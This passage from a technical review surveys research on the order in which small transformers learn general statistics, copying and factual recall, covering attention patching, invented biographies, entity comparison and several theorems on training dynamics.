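$$P(j\mid i)=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times *j* has followed *i*, and $N_i$ is the number of times anything has followed *i*. This gives B a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67.

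Two-layer transformers with no feed-forward layers began by giving all symbols the same probability. They soon began predicting each symbol in proportion to its count in the prompt, continued this way for a long time, and then switched abruptly to using counts of symbol pairs. One-layer models never made the switch. When each symbol depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer went through a further stage, moving from counts of single symbols to pairs to triples.

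Chang and colleagues found the same order in language models, but here the statistics describe the prompt, not the training text. Simple predictions can therefore come first even when the model has no feed-forward layers and there are no permanent associations to store in them. So the difference between storing pairs and copying answers can't fully explain why common words come before answers that depend on the prompt.

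Edelman and colleagues also tested whether the early strategy delays the later one. They trained models on chains in which every symbol is equally common in the long run, so counting single symbols is useless. These models learned to count pairs much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that a simple strategy can delay a better one. Another possible explanation is that, on the changed chains, all improvement has to come from counting pairs, which may make the training signal for pairs stronger. The plateau also depends on the model. A simplified model with far fewer parts spent little or no time counting single symbols, although it could have done so.

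This experiment always uses new sequences, and *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the results assume unlimited data. With a limited set of chains, a model could memorize some of them instead of estimating each one from the prompt.

A useful test for the problem of "the" and "Mary" would be to lower α toward zero in the task with τ and see whether copying appears sooner. Chen and colleagues say that other values of α give similar results, but they do not report whether α changes how soon copying appears. Without that comparison, their experiment shows that the model learns to predict τ before *y*, but not that learning τ delays learning *y*.

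### Starting an answer and continuing it

Recall from the prompt may itself involve more than one ability. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a transformer with 2.4 million weights on interleaved series of vectors. Each series follows its own hidden rule,

$$x_{i+1}=U x_i,$$

where *U* is a random rotation or reflection in five dimensions. A label marks the beginning of each segment, and the labels change their meaning from one sequence to the next. A test prompt might contain ten vectors from series A and ten from series B, followed by A's label again. The model then has to resume series A where it stopped.

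The model must use the label to predict the first resumed vector, since nothing else identifies the series. The label would still be enough to predict the second, but the model can also identify the series from the first resumed vector.

The model learned to predict the later vectors of a resumed series well before it learned to predict the first. Its predictions of the first vector improved sharply after about 15 million training sequences when the prompt contained one series, and after about 25 million when it contained five.

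Two changes to the prompt showed that the model used different information for its first prediction than for later ones. When the team replaced A's label with B's but continued with vectors from A, the first prediction was badly wrong, while later ones were almost as good as before. The team then constructed series that all passed through the same vector when they resumed, so only the label identified which series was continuing. The model still predicted the shared vector, but its error on the next one was about 100 times as large as normal. It had not learned to use the label beyond the first step. An analysis of the model's internal connections found separate circuits for the two predictions.

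The team found a similar gap in OLMo, a language model with public checkpoints, on a translation task with examples in the prompt. During training, the model could produce the second token of a translation before it could produce the first. This is a useful check on a real language model, but the second token may be easier because ordinary associations between tokens can often supply the next piece of a word once the first is in place.

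This result affects how to interpret the Pythia curves, which score only the first token after "gave a drink to" or "is located in", where "the" is also a likely next word. A model might be able to finish an answer correctly at a checkpoint where it almost never begins one. Researchers could test this by giving each checkpoint the first part of a longer answer and scoring the rest. They would also need to check how well the model completes the same words without the question.

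### Competition later in training

Copying can also change after a model has learned it. Bietti and colleagues found that the output matrix and the feed-forward matrix drifted slightly from their separate roles late in training on the trigger task. They suggest that the feed-forward matrix had begun to use the copied character as well as the current one, which would help determine when the model relies on the copy. If so, the two matrices were starting to work together, and the small drop in each one's test score doesn't mean that the model was losing its ability to copy.

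Copying did get worse in the image task of Kapl and colleagues, probably because the labels there stayed the same and the model could memorize them instead of copying. In the trigger task, the outputs change with every sequence, so the model cannot predict them from memory.

In a version of the trigger task that is closer to the image task, Bietti and colleagues drew outputs from the characters that usually follow the trigger in Shakespeare, rather than evenly from all 65 characters. The output for "t" was then often "h", which a model can guess without looking back. Models trained this way copied less accurately when tested on unusual outputs, while models trained on evenly drawn outputs did well on both common and unusual ones. The team suggests that once stored pairs predict an output well, little error remains to train the copying circuit. But evenly drawn outputs are also more varied,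 which may help by itself.

If competition from memory also weakens copying in language models, the effect should be much larger for familiar facts, such as Madrid's country, than for the names of strangers.

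## Controlled experiments with invented facts: general statistics, a plateau, then recall

The copying experiments didn't require models to remember anything about a particular subject. To study how recall develops, researchers need facts that a model can neither guess nor copy, and they need to control how often each fact appears. Facts about invented people meet both requirements. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on biographies of such people and tracked how well the models recalled facts about them.

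### Invented biographies

The team adapted a task that Allen-Zhu and Li introduced in 2023. A program first creates a population, by default 64,000 people, and gives each person a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city. It draws every attribute at random, so a model can't work out one fact from another.

To write a biography, the program picks a person, chooses a sentence template for each attribute, fills in the details and shuffles the six sentences. One sentence might read "James Frida Zhu received their education in Erasmus University, Rotterdam." Each sentence names the subject and indicates the relation before it gives the answer. The answer almost never appears earlier in the biography, so the model has to get it from its weights.

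The program splits each attribute's 25 templates differently for each person, using 20 in training and reserving five for testing. At test time, the model has seen the template with other people but never with the person in question, so it can't answer by repeating a memorized sentence.

The standard model has 8 layers and 44 million weights, not counting embeddings. It trains for 16,000 steps on 128 newly written biographies per step, about 2 million in total, or 32 per person.

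These sentences are also worded so that the answer comes next, where a generic word such as "the" would rarely fit. Unlike the Madrid prompt, they therefore measure knowledge of the fact with little influence from phrasing.

### The loss of a model that knows nobody

There are 200 universities, all equally likely. If a model knows this but knows nothing about any individual, the best it can do is give each university a probability of 1/200. Its average loss is then

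$$-\sum_{i=1}^{200}\frac{1}{200}\ln\frac{1}{200}=\ln 200\approx 5.3$$

nats, the unit for losses that use natural logarithms. This is the no-knowledge baseline for universities. A model with a lower average loss must have learned something about particular people. The same calculation works for the other attributes:

| Attribute | Equally likely values | Baseline loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Field of study | 100 | 4.6 |
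| University | 200 | 5.3 |
| Employer | 500 | 6.2 |
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.7 |
| Current city | 800 | 6.7 |
| Birth date | about 75,000 | 11.2 |

The average is about 6.8. (Many answers are several tokens long, and the loss adds up over all of them.)

To reach the baseline, a model must learn to use the relation. If it knew all the possible answers but ignored the relation, it would divide its probability among six kinds of answer, so each university would get 1/1,200 and the loss on universities would be 7.1. A model at the baseline lacks only the link to the subject. Given the Madrid prompt, a model in the same state would give each country its usual share of probability, whatever the city.

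### Three phases

Zucchet and colleagues found that training goes through three phases. In the first, which is very short, the loss on the answers falls to the no-knowledge baseline as the model learns which values go with which relation. In the second phase, the loss stays there, often for a long time, and the model almost never gets a complete answer right. In the third, the loss falls below the baseline and accuracy rises as the model links individual people to their attributes.

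The pattern was the same for different learning rates, batch sizes and population sizes, and for models with up to 400 million weights. It also appeared in a recurrent network, which has no attention layers. A mathematical analysis of a simpler version of the task finds a similar relation-only stage.

The model first predicts the answer from the relation alone, then from the subject and relation together. This resembles the progression from shorter to longer n-grams in ordinary text, but with parts of a fact in place of tokens. It also shows that a general prediction can precede a specific one even when no common function word, such as "the", competes with the answer.

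In tests with populations of 4,000 to 256,000 people, the length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the population. Doubling the population halves how often each person appears, so the plateau ended after roughly the same number of biographies per person. This suggests that the model needs repeated training on the same people before it can start to learn about them individually, but it doesn't show what the repetition does.

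### Replacing the attention patterns

The network keeps changing during the plateau, even though the loss barely moves. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that it was forming a recall circuit, the components that carry a subject's attribute to the position of the answer. Geva and colleagues traced this route in trained models, where feed-forward layers add information at the subject's last token and attention later extracts it.

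The circuit matters for learning as well as for answering. When a model predicts the wrong university, training has to correct the weights that process the person's name, and the correction reaches the name through attention. In the notation used earlier, if an attention layer gives the name at position *s* a weight of $a_{ts}$ when predicting the answer at position *t*, the correction it passes back to the name is

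$$a_{ts}\,W^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}.$$

Assuming fixed attention weights, the correction that reaches the name is a tenth as strong if the name gets 2% of the attention instead of 20%. Most of the correction goes to other words, where it can't help the model link the person to the university.

To test this explanation, the team used a technique they call attention patching:

1. They trained a reference model and saved checkpoints along the way.
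2. They started a new model from the reference model's original random weights.
3. Throughout the new model's training, they replaced its attention weights with those that one saved checkpoint produced for the same text. All its other weights trained as usual.

If the plateau is the time a model takes to learn where to attend, a model given good attention patterns from the start shouldn't have one. A new model given patterns from after the reference model's plateau did learn without a plateau. Patterns from later checkpoints generally worked better, and most of the improvement came from changes in the patterns during the reference model's plateau.

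Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were an exception and worked much worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model was learning which kind of answer follows which relation, so it attended to words like "received their education in" and gave little attention to the name. An untrained model spreads its attention almost evenly, so the name gets some. The team measured attention to the name directly and found that it was low in the first phase and rose throughout the plateau.

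So the way a model learns general statistics can temporarily make specific facts harder to learn. This is one of the clearest results in the literature linking early general predictions to the delay in specific ones. But the early attention patterns were harmful partly because the new model had to keep them throughout training, whereas an ordinary model can correct its attention as it learns.

Attention patterns from a fully trained reference model might carry information about individuals, since that model has already learned about them and its attention could differ from person to person. This seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because the patterns improved during the plateau, when the reference model had still learned almost nothing about individuals. A stricter test would take the patterns from a model trained on a different population.

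### Why the plateau lasts as long as it does

Zucchet and colleagues consider two general explanations for the plateau besides the unfinished circuit. The model may have to train on several biographies of the same person before it learns that the attributes belong to that person. Or the weights may be near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat in every direction although lower values exist further away.

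The near-linear growth of the plateau's length with population size suggests that the model needs repeated exposure to each person. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the patched model had no plateau even though it was trained on each person no more often than an ordinary model was. Exposure probably still affects how quickly the circuit forms. Attending to a name reduces the loss only if the model has begun to link the name to an attribute, and it has few chances to learn that link when the name seldom recurs.

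None of the experiments measured the shape of the loss surface, so the evidence for a saddle point is indirect. A saddle point is also compatible with an unfinished circuit. Recall may stall for the same reason that induction heads do in the analysis by Muşat and colleagues. Stored links and attention to the name are each of little use without the other.

The best-supported account is therefore that the plateau lasts until the model can connect answers to names, and that how often each person appears in training strongly affects how long this takes. The recurrent network also plateaus, which suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to attention, since that network also has to carry information from the name to the answer.

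### Uneven frequencies and a warm-up

If a circuit that forms for some people also works for others, a model should leave the plateau sooner when a few people appear very often. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making the probability of choosing the *i*-th person proportional to

$$i^{-\alpha}.$$

With α = 0, everyone is equally common. With α = 1, frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common person appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. For 64,000 people and α = 0.6, the most common person would appear in about 9,900 of the 2 million biographies and the rarest in about 13, compared with 32 each at α = 0.

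Uneven frequencies shortened the plateau, which was shortest with an exponent between 0.6 and 0.8 for every population size. Higher exponents lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people. After the plateau, however, an uneven distribution slows learning about the rare people, who make up most of the population. The exponent that gave the most knowledge at the end of training was therefore higher for large populations and short training runs, where the plateau takes up more of the training.

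A "warm-up" avoids much of this trade-off. The model first trains on a small group of people and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, a model trained this way answered 94.9% of questions correctly. A model trained on only 83,000 people throughout reached 97.7% on those people, but this amounts to only 63.3% across all 128,000. The warm-up's success is further evidence that much of what the model learns during the plateau carries over to new people.

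Recall of the biographies has features of both reasoning, where many facts arrive together, and memory, where frequent facts come first. All the facts depend on a shared circuit, and the model learns almost none of them until that circuit forms. After that, the model knows people better the more often they have appeared. In one run, it knew nearly all the attributes of common people when its accuracy on the others was still about 50%.

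### Confident answers about strangers

A well-calibrated model's attribute loss would stay at the no-knowledge baseline for people it has never encountered. Zucchet and colleagues tested this with 16,000 people absent from training. The model's attribute loss for these people rose above the baseline at about the time it began to learn about the people in its training text.

A loss above the baseline means that the model is confidently wrong. Suppose that, for a person who was not in the training data, the model picks one of 200 universities at random, gives it a probability of 90%, and divides the rest equally among the other 199. It will be right once in 200 cases on average, and its average loss will be 7.6. A model that had learned nothing about any individual would have a lower loss, 5.3, by giving all 200 universities equal probability.

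The shared circuit may help explain this. It retrieves something for any name, and every stranger's name resembles the names of people the model was trained on. The program draws first names from a list of 900, so about 70 people share each one in a population of 64,000. Zucchet and colleagues do not establish which people from training influence the answer for a stranger.

The model was less confident about people it had not seen in training than about those it had, so its probabilities give some indication of whether it has learned the answer, but a confident prediction doesn't prove that it has. If language models behave the same way, a model that has learned where Madrid and Oslo are might also give a particular country for a made-up town, and a high probability for that country would reveal nothing about the town.

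### Adding new people to a trained model

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new text. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on biographies of new people, its knowledge of the original 64,000 people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The loss on the original people rose close to the no-knowledge baseline, although the model still answered some questions about them correctly. The collapse was worse when there were more new people.

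Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final damage but didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning the model on people it had rarely seen caused no such collapse and raised its accuracy on them from about 50% to almost 70%. The collapse therefore seems to come from new names rather than from fine-tuning in general.

The model's attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, so the recall circuit was probably still working and the damage was mainly in the stored associations. To check whether such damage can occur without attention, the team trained a small feed-forward network on 8,192 random input-output pairs and then added new ones. Performance on the old pairs fell in much the same way. This supports the explanation but doesn't show which weights changed in the transformer.

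### More varied contexts

In the biographies, each person appears in 20 templates per attribute. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied the effect of changing the variety of contexts. Their 100 facts are pairs of tokens, such as a token for Paris and one for France, with no separate relation. Each sequence contains one pair among 48 filler tokens, and a 4-layer transformer learns to predict every next token.

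Ten templates determine the filler. A template can have its own rules for which filler token follows which, its own positions for the two tokens of the fact, or both. The team varied how many of the ten templates each fact appeared in, from one to nine. Each fact and each template occurred about equally often in every version, so only the combinations of facts and templates changed. To test a model, they gave it the first half of a sequence, which contains the fact's first token, and checked whether it produced the second token in the second half.

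Every model eventually recalled facts perfectly when they appeared in a familiar template. More varied templates delayed this, but only slightly if they differed just in position. The models also learned where to put a fact before they learned which fact to put there, much as the models of Zucchet and colleagues learned the kind of answer first.

The advantage of variety appeared when the team combined facts with templates in which the model had never seen them. Models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates often failed this test, and more training didn't help. According to a plain-language summary of *Facts in Stats*, they failed because they tied facts to the few contexts in which they appeared. When the positions were the same in all templates, low variety caused only a slight delay. After 3,000 steps, models with intermediate variety did best, but by step 16,000 those with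 high variety had caught up.

When Behnia and colleagues made the filler more complex, for example by using 25 filler tokens instead of three, the models took longer to learn the facts, even though the facts stayed the same. So learning the filler statistics and learning the facts aren't independent, but the experiment doesn't show that a model must learn the statistics first.

### Does this conflict with the attention account?

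Behnia and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that limit recall. They took selected parts from a model trained with high variety, froze them, and trained the rest on data in which each fact appeared in a single template. For attention, they used the patching method of Zucchet and colleagues.

Good attention patterns restored the model's ability to place facts correctly and greatly improved its predictions of the filler, but they did not restore recall in new templates. A good embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, had a similar effect. A good unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into scores, did not restore recall by itself. Recall improved greatly only when the good unembedding matrix was combined with either the good embedding matrix or the good attention patterns.

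The unembedding also accounted for the delay in learning facts that appeared in many templates. With a frozen, well-trained unembedding, models learned the facts at about the same speed whether each fact appeared in five templates or nine.

This is compatible with the finding that attention patterns alone remove the plateau, because the two groups measured different things. Zucchet and colleagues asked why a model takes so long to start learning facts when each person appears in many templates. Behnia and colleagues asked why recall fails in new contexts when variety is low, and why learning slows as variety rises. A model can attend to the right places and still tie its answers to particular contexts.

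Attention also has less to do in *Facts in Stats* than in the biographies. A person's name in the biographies consists of several tokens, and the model has to combine it with one of six relations. In *Facts in Stats*, the subject is a single token with only one possible answer. The frozen unembedding also came from a model trained on the same 100 facts. It already contains a well-learned direction for "France", so the new model only has to learn the rest of the link from Paris to France.

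Together, the results show that attention is not always the only bottleneck. Zucchet and colleagues did not replace the unembedding in their models, so it may also contribute to the plateau they observed. Giving a model a trained unembedding at the start of the biography task would show whether it does.

### When the more common name wins

The invented facts in these experiments are far simpler than natural text. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, used natural text and real countries in a controlled experiment. They asked models which of two countries is larger, for example France or Brazil. Both answers are in the prompt, but the model has to use stored information about the countries' sizes to choose between them. The task therefore combines elements of copying and factual recall.

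At each checkpoint, the team compared the probabilities of the two names and fitted a simple statistical model to predict which one the language model would choose. It used three features:

- how often each country had appeared in the training text so far
- which country came first in the prompt
- how large each country really is

If the prediction became much less accurate without one of these features, the team concluded that the language model's choices depended on it.

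Models with 163 million weights were trained on natural text with added sentences stating which of two countries is larger. When these sentences made up 0.1% of the text, the models first tended to choose the more common country, then tended to choose by position in the prompt, and from about step 2,500 increasingly chose the larger country. With 1% of such sentences, the models skipped the stage of choosing by position. With 0.01% or none, they never learned to choose by size. In every case, the tendency to choose the more common country peaked at about step 200, after some 50 million tokens.

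In the natural-text mixture, the most common country appeared 6,800 times as often as the rarest. When the team selected natural text in which all countries were about equally common, the frequency phase became much weaker. When they also balanced the added sentences, the phase nearly disappeared and the models learned to choose by size sooner. The conference abstract of *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* says the phase disappears, which is slightly stronger than the full results support. These results are good evidence that uneven frequencies cause the early preference, but they aren't conclusive, because balancing the countries also changed the topics in the text.

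This differs from the biographies, where uneven frequencies helped, probably because the frequencies apply to different things. (Chan and colleagues cite Zucchet and colleagues as finding that balanced data shorten the plateau, but Zucchet and colleagues found the opposite.) In the biographies, some people appeared more often than others, which helped the model build a circuit, but their names were never possible answers. In the comparison task, the names are possible answers, so a model can lower its loss by favoring the common ones. Larger countries also tend to appear more often, which makes frequency a partly useful guide to size.

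The team then tested OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, which trained on natural text without the added sentences. For country area, all four started with a brief frequency phase and then chose by position. The 32-billion model began to choose by size after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion model after about 1 trillion, but the two smaller models never did.

To check that the early preference for common names wasn't partial knowledge of size, Chan and colleagues also asked for the smaller country, the earlier birth year and so on. The more common name is usually the wrong answer to these questions. At the largest model's first available checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, name frequency was still the best predictor of the model's answers in 8 of 9 such tasks. They also retrained the 1-billion-parameter model from the start for 1,000 steps, and frequency dominated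 within the first 200 steps for most tasks.

The phases therefore occur in the same order in larger and newer models than Pythia, although only the small models give evidence about the cause of that order. The late phase also doesn't test factual recall alone, because a small model could learn to rank countries from the added comparisons without storing any areas. It did well on pairs of countries that the team had left out of those comparisons, so it hadn't just memorized each pair, but it could have inferred their order from the others.

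### Recalling a fact when the prompt doesn't state the relation

In the biographies, phrases such as "received their education in" indicate which attribute to retrieve. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* tests whether a model that can recall facts from such phrases can also infer the relation from examples. A prompt might pair Niagara Falls with Canada and the Colosseum with Italy, then end with the Parthenon.

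The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on artificial sequences describing 256 subjects with eight attributes each. A long run of filler tokens before each answer indicated the relation. As with the biographies, the model first learned to give the right kind of answer and then the exact one. But when the prompt contained only examples, its accuracy was close to zero.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on prompts with examples, using half of the subjects. Afterward, it could also answer such prompts about the other half. The fine-tuning text didn't include facts about those subjects, so the model must have kept these facts from its original training and learned a new way to retrieve them. Fine-tuning on prompts with a few filler tokens between subject and answer also worked, even though the test prompts had no filler tokens.

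A simplified model without feed-forward layers shows how this can happen. One attention head raises the scores of all answers that fit the relation, and another lowers the scores of all answers that don't belong to the subject. For the Parthenon's country, the scores would be:

| Possible answer | Relation head | Subject head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy | +1 | −1 | 0 |
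| The Parthenon's construction date | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The Colosseum's construction date | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Only Greece fits both the relation and the subject. During fine-tuning, the relation head learns to attend to the answers in the examples, such as Canada and Italy, instead of to words that state the relation. The stored links between subjects and their attributes can stay unchanged. The researchers found heads with these roles in a trained model, although models that started from different random weights sometimes used another method.

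The experiment shows that a model can store facts without being able to retrieve them from every suitable prompt, but not that ordinary pretraining always leaves this gap. The artificial training text never listed several subjects with the same attribute, whereas real text contains many such lists. Even without fine-tuning, Pythia gets better at tasks with examples in the prompt.

Models with equally good factual recall can also perform differently after fine-tuning. Two simplified models, one trained on 256 subjects and the other on 2,048, recalled every fact when the prompt stated the relation. After fine-tuning on 32 subjects, the model trained on 2,048 was worse at answering questions about the rest. Its heads had matched the two roles less closely even before fine-tuning.

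## Mathematical analysis: why the frequent continuation is learned first

In several artificial tasks, small transformers learned a general prediction before a specific one. To find out why gradient descent favors that order, researchers simplify the models until they can calculate how a training step changes each weight.

### What one training step stores

The calculation starts from the associative memory of Bietti and colleagues, $W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j u_i^{\top}$, in which $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from token *i* to token *j*. If the vectors for different tokens are perpendicular and have length 1, $\alpha_{ij}$ is also the score that *j* gets as the next token after *i*. Random vectors nearly meet this condition, since in 256 dimensions the dot product of two of them is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06, in magnitude.

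For the cross-entropy loss, a training step changes each link in proportion to the gap between the true probability and the model's prediction:

$$\Delta\alpha_{ij}=\eta\,p(i)\,\big[\,p(j\mid i)-\hat p(j\mid i)\,\big].$$

Here η is the learning rate, *p*(*i*) is how often *i* is the current token, and $\hat p$ is the model's probability.

The ten invented sentences about Anna and Tom can serve as training text. They contain 30 different words and 48 pairs of neighboring words, 10 of which start with "to". A matrix of zeros gives every word a probability of 1/30, so with η = 1 the first step produces these links:

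| Pair | Occurrences | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| to the | 6 | 10/48 × (6/10 − 1/30) | 0.118 |
| wants to | 1 | 1/48 × (1 − 1/30) | 0.020 |
| to school | 1 | 10/48 × (1/10 − 1/30) | 0.014 |
| to river | 0 | 10/48 × (0 − 1/30) | −0.007 |

In these sentences, "to" always follows "wants", while "the" follows "to" only 60% of the time. After the first step, the link from "to" to "the" is nevertheless about six times as strong as the link from "wants" to "to", because that step favors frequent pairs, even over pairs in which the next word is certain. The advantage fades because each correction shrinks as the prediction approaches the true probability. The matrix still learns the rarer pairs, only later, because with fixed embeddings the loss has no false minimum in which training could get stuck.

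### A fixed answer and a changing one

Pair frequency seems unable to explain the task in which a trigger *q* precedes either a generic token τ or the correct output *y*, since the two are equally common after *q*. But τ is the same token in every sequence, while *y* can be any of 65 characters. A feed-forward layer that sees only *q* can't tell which one is correct this time. If it starts at zero, the first step changes its scores by

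$$\tau:\ \ 0.5-\tfrac{1}{66}=0.485,\qquad \text{each possible } y:\ \ \tfrac{0.5}{65}-\tfrac{1}{66}=-0.007.$$

The step raises the score of τ and slightly lowers the score of every correct output. Together, the correct outputs are as common as τ, but *q* is linked to any one of them 65 times less often than to τ.

In Theorem 1, Chen and colleagues compare this with what an attention layer learns in the same step. Their simplified model has one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer, which read the same input and add their scores. All trained weights start at zero. The input at each position already includes the previous token's identity, which a real transformer would need an earlier attention head to supply.

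The theorem concerns the margin Δ, the score of τ minus the highest score of any other character. For one step on *m* sequences of length *T*, with separate learning rates $\eta_f$ and $\eta_v$ for the two layers, it gives (leaving out logarithmic factors)

$$\Delta_{\text{ff}}=\eta_f\Big[\alpha\pm O\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\Big)\Big],$$

$$\Delta_{\text{attn}}=\eta_v\Big[\tfrac{\alpha}{N}\pm O\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1m\Big(\tfrac{1}{TN}+\tfrac{1}{N^2}\Big)}+\tfrac1m\Big)\Big].$$

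The plain α is the probability of τ after the trigger, and *N* is the number of ordinary characters. With α = 0.5, *N* = 65 and both learning rates set to 1, the feed-forward margin is about 0.5 and the attention margin is about 0.008. After this step, the feed-forward layer alone would make τ 1.65 times as likely as its nearest rival, while attention alone would make it 1.008 times as likely.

The factor of *N* comes from averaging. At first, attention spreads evenly over the sequence, so each character makes up about 1/65 of its output. The step links τ to each of these characters with a strength of about α/65. On a new sequence, the model averages these 65 weak links, and the average is still about α/65. The feed-forward layer, by contrast, always receives *q* undiluted.

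### Signal size and sampling noise

A batch of training text is a sample, so its frequencies differ slightly from the true ones. The feed-forward layer depends on the share of sequences in which τ is the answer. For 512 sequences, the batch size in the experiments, this share is typically off by 0.02, which is small compared with a signal of 0.5.

The attention signal is only α/*N*, and the bound on its error contains a term of about 1/*m*. The bound guarantees that the signal exceeds the error only when 1/*m* is well below 1/*N*, which takes on the order of *N* sequences or more. The attention layer would also need a learning rate about *N* times as high to reach the same margin. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues name gradient noise as a key factor in why feed-forward layers learn the generic token.

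The theorem is weaker on this point than the abstract suggests, because it gives an upper limit for the error and does not prove that attention fails with fewer sequences. The paper's variance formula gives a typical error of about 0.0004 in one of the attention links for 512 sequences of 256 characters. The signal in that link is 0.0077, which is 18 times the error. For the feed-forward layer, the signal is 23 times the error. In this example, attention's signal is therefore much smaller than the feed-forward layer's, but not much noisier relative to its size. At equal learning rates, the difference in size is enough to explain why the feed-forward layer learns τ first.

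The assumption of equal learning rates may not hold for language models, though, because they are usually trained with optimizers such as Adam, which scale up the steps for weights whose gradients are small. This could remove much of the attention layer's disadvantage in gradient size. Chen and colleagues trained their two-layer models on this task with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, so their experiments don't show how much of the effect would remain with an optimizer like Adam.

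Supplying the previous token by hand probably makes the result more convincing, because the feed-forward layer still learns faster even though the attention layer has less to learn. But neither the theorem nor the experiments can show whether a model first learns that "the" is common or that "the" follows "in", because every training prediction comes after *q*.

Some of the result holds beyond one training step and one layer. The two-layer model with nonlinear feed-forward layers also learned τ first and stored it mainly in its last feed-forward layer. Chen and colleagues also tried a task closer to choosing between Mary and John. The trigger occurs three times before the end, followed once by the correct output and twice by a distractor, and the model must find the output that appears only once. Removing the last feed-forward layer improved accuracy in models with three to seven layers.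 With Adam, truncating that layer's input matrix helped in models with three and four layers, while a five-layer model failed to train. These results agree with the theorem about where τ is stored, but not all of them test the order of learning.

### How attention turns to the correct output

Theorem 2 covers training after the feed-forward layer gives τ its true probability. The errors on τ then average to zero over the training text, so the attention layer learns almost entirely from errors on the correct outputs.

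In a long sequence, the correct output appears about 2 − α times as often as an ordinary character (1.7 times when α = 0.3), because it turns up both in the ordinary text and after the trigger. This excess is a weak clue, but even evenly spread attention picks it up, so the value matrix, which determines what attention carries over, learns to raise the score of whatever character is attended to. Attending to the right positions then improves the prediction. The theorem shows that the next step gives more attention to positions just after *q*, and among those, more to *y* than to τ. Bietti and colleagues found the same backward order when there was no generic token to learn.

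The predicted preference for positions after *q* is of order $1/N^3$, and the preference for *y* over τ is of order $1/N^4$. For *N* = 65, these are about 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁸, before multiplying by the learning rate and other constants. The theorem thus gives the direction in which attention starts to move, but changes this small are far from enough to form a working copying circuit.

The proof assumes unlimited data, perpendicular embeddings and an α of at most about 0.38. It also relies on τ being rare in the sequences, whereas "the" is common. The main experiment used α = 0.5, above this limit, and its attention head still learned to ignore τ, so the limit is probably needed only for the proof.

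A more important assumption for the order of learning is that the feed-forward layer keeps the probability of τ at exactly α for every sequence. Theorem 2 starts with τ already learned, so it describes how copying can follow but can't show that τ must be learned first or that learning τ slows the learning of copying.

### Two kinds of information in one matrix

Theorem 3 covers only the last step of a model without feed-forward layers, after attention has found the correct token. In this step, a single matrix receives that token and must learn to assign a probability of 1 − α to it and α to τ. The proof applies to the case with two ordinary tokens, perpendicular embeddings, a matrix that starts at zero, and α between 0.2 and 0.4.

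Throughout training, the matrix consists of two components. The first, the copying component, raises the score of the input token and lowers the other ordinary token's score by the same amount. The second doesn't depend on the input token and only adjusts τ's score relative to those of the two ordinary tokens. The table gives an example with α = 0.3 and token 1 as the input, at a point in training when the copying component has a strength of 3.

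| | Token 1 (correct) | Token 2 | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the copying component | 3.00 | −3.00 | 0 |
| Score from the generic component | −0.72 | −0.72 | 1.44 |
| Total score | 2.28 | −3.72 | 1.44 |
| Probability, full matrix | 0.70 | 0.002 | 0.30 |
| Probability, copying component only | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

The generic component has the smaller singular value, so rank truncation removes it. The probability of τ stays at 0.3 under the full matrix, but under the truncated matrix it falls in proportion to 1/√*t*, where *t* is the training time.

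This looks like a miniature version of LASER, but it doesn't scale up well. The same symmetry holds for *N* ordinary tokens, where one component still handles τ and the remaining *N* − 1 handle copying. Late in training, the ratio of the generic component's singular value to that of the copying components approaches

$$\frac{N-1}{\sqrt{N+1}}.$$

The ratio is 0.58 for two tokens, 1 for three and about 7.9 for 65. With 65 tokens, the generic component would be the strongest, so rank truncation would keep τ and remove part of the copying. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that with many tokens the generic part may not have the smallest singular value, in which case plain truncation is the wrong method. Their experiments with random embeddings used only three tokens. Theorem 3 therefore shows that one matrix can hold the two kinds of information in separable parts, but it doesn't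 explain why removing the weakest parts suppresses "the" in Pythia.

### A relation before its facts

The theorems so far concern copying. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) contains the most relevant proof for factual recall. In its task, each sequence contains one subject and one relation at random positions among filler tokens, and the model has to give the answer. Every relation has its own set of answers, so if the relation is "capital", the answer must be a capital.

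They analyze a single attention head without the softmax. The score of an answer *a* is

$$\xi_a=\sum_t k(z_t)\,V(a,z_t),$$

where *k*(*z*) is the attention that token *z* receives and *V*(*a*,*z*) is how strongly *z* supports the answer *a*. Both start close to zero, and each can grow only as fast as the other allows:

$$\frac{dV(a,z)}{dt}=k(z)\,g(a,z),\qquad \frac{dk(z)}{dt}=\sum_a V(a,z)\,g(a,z).$$

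The error signal *g*(*a*,*z*) is the true probability of *a* minus its predicted probability, summed over the prompts that contain *z* and divided by the total number of prompts.

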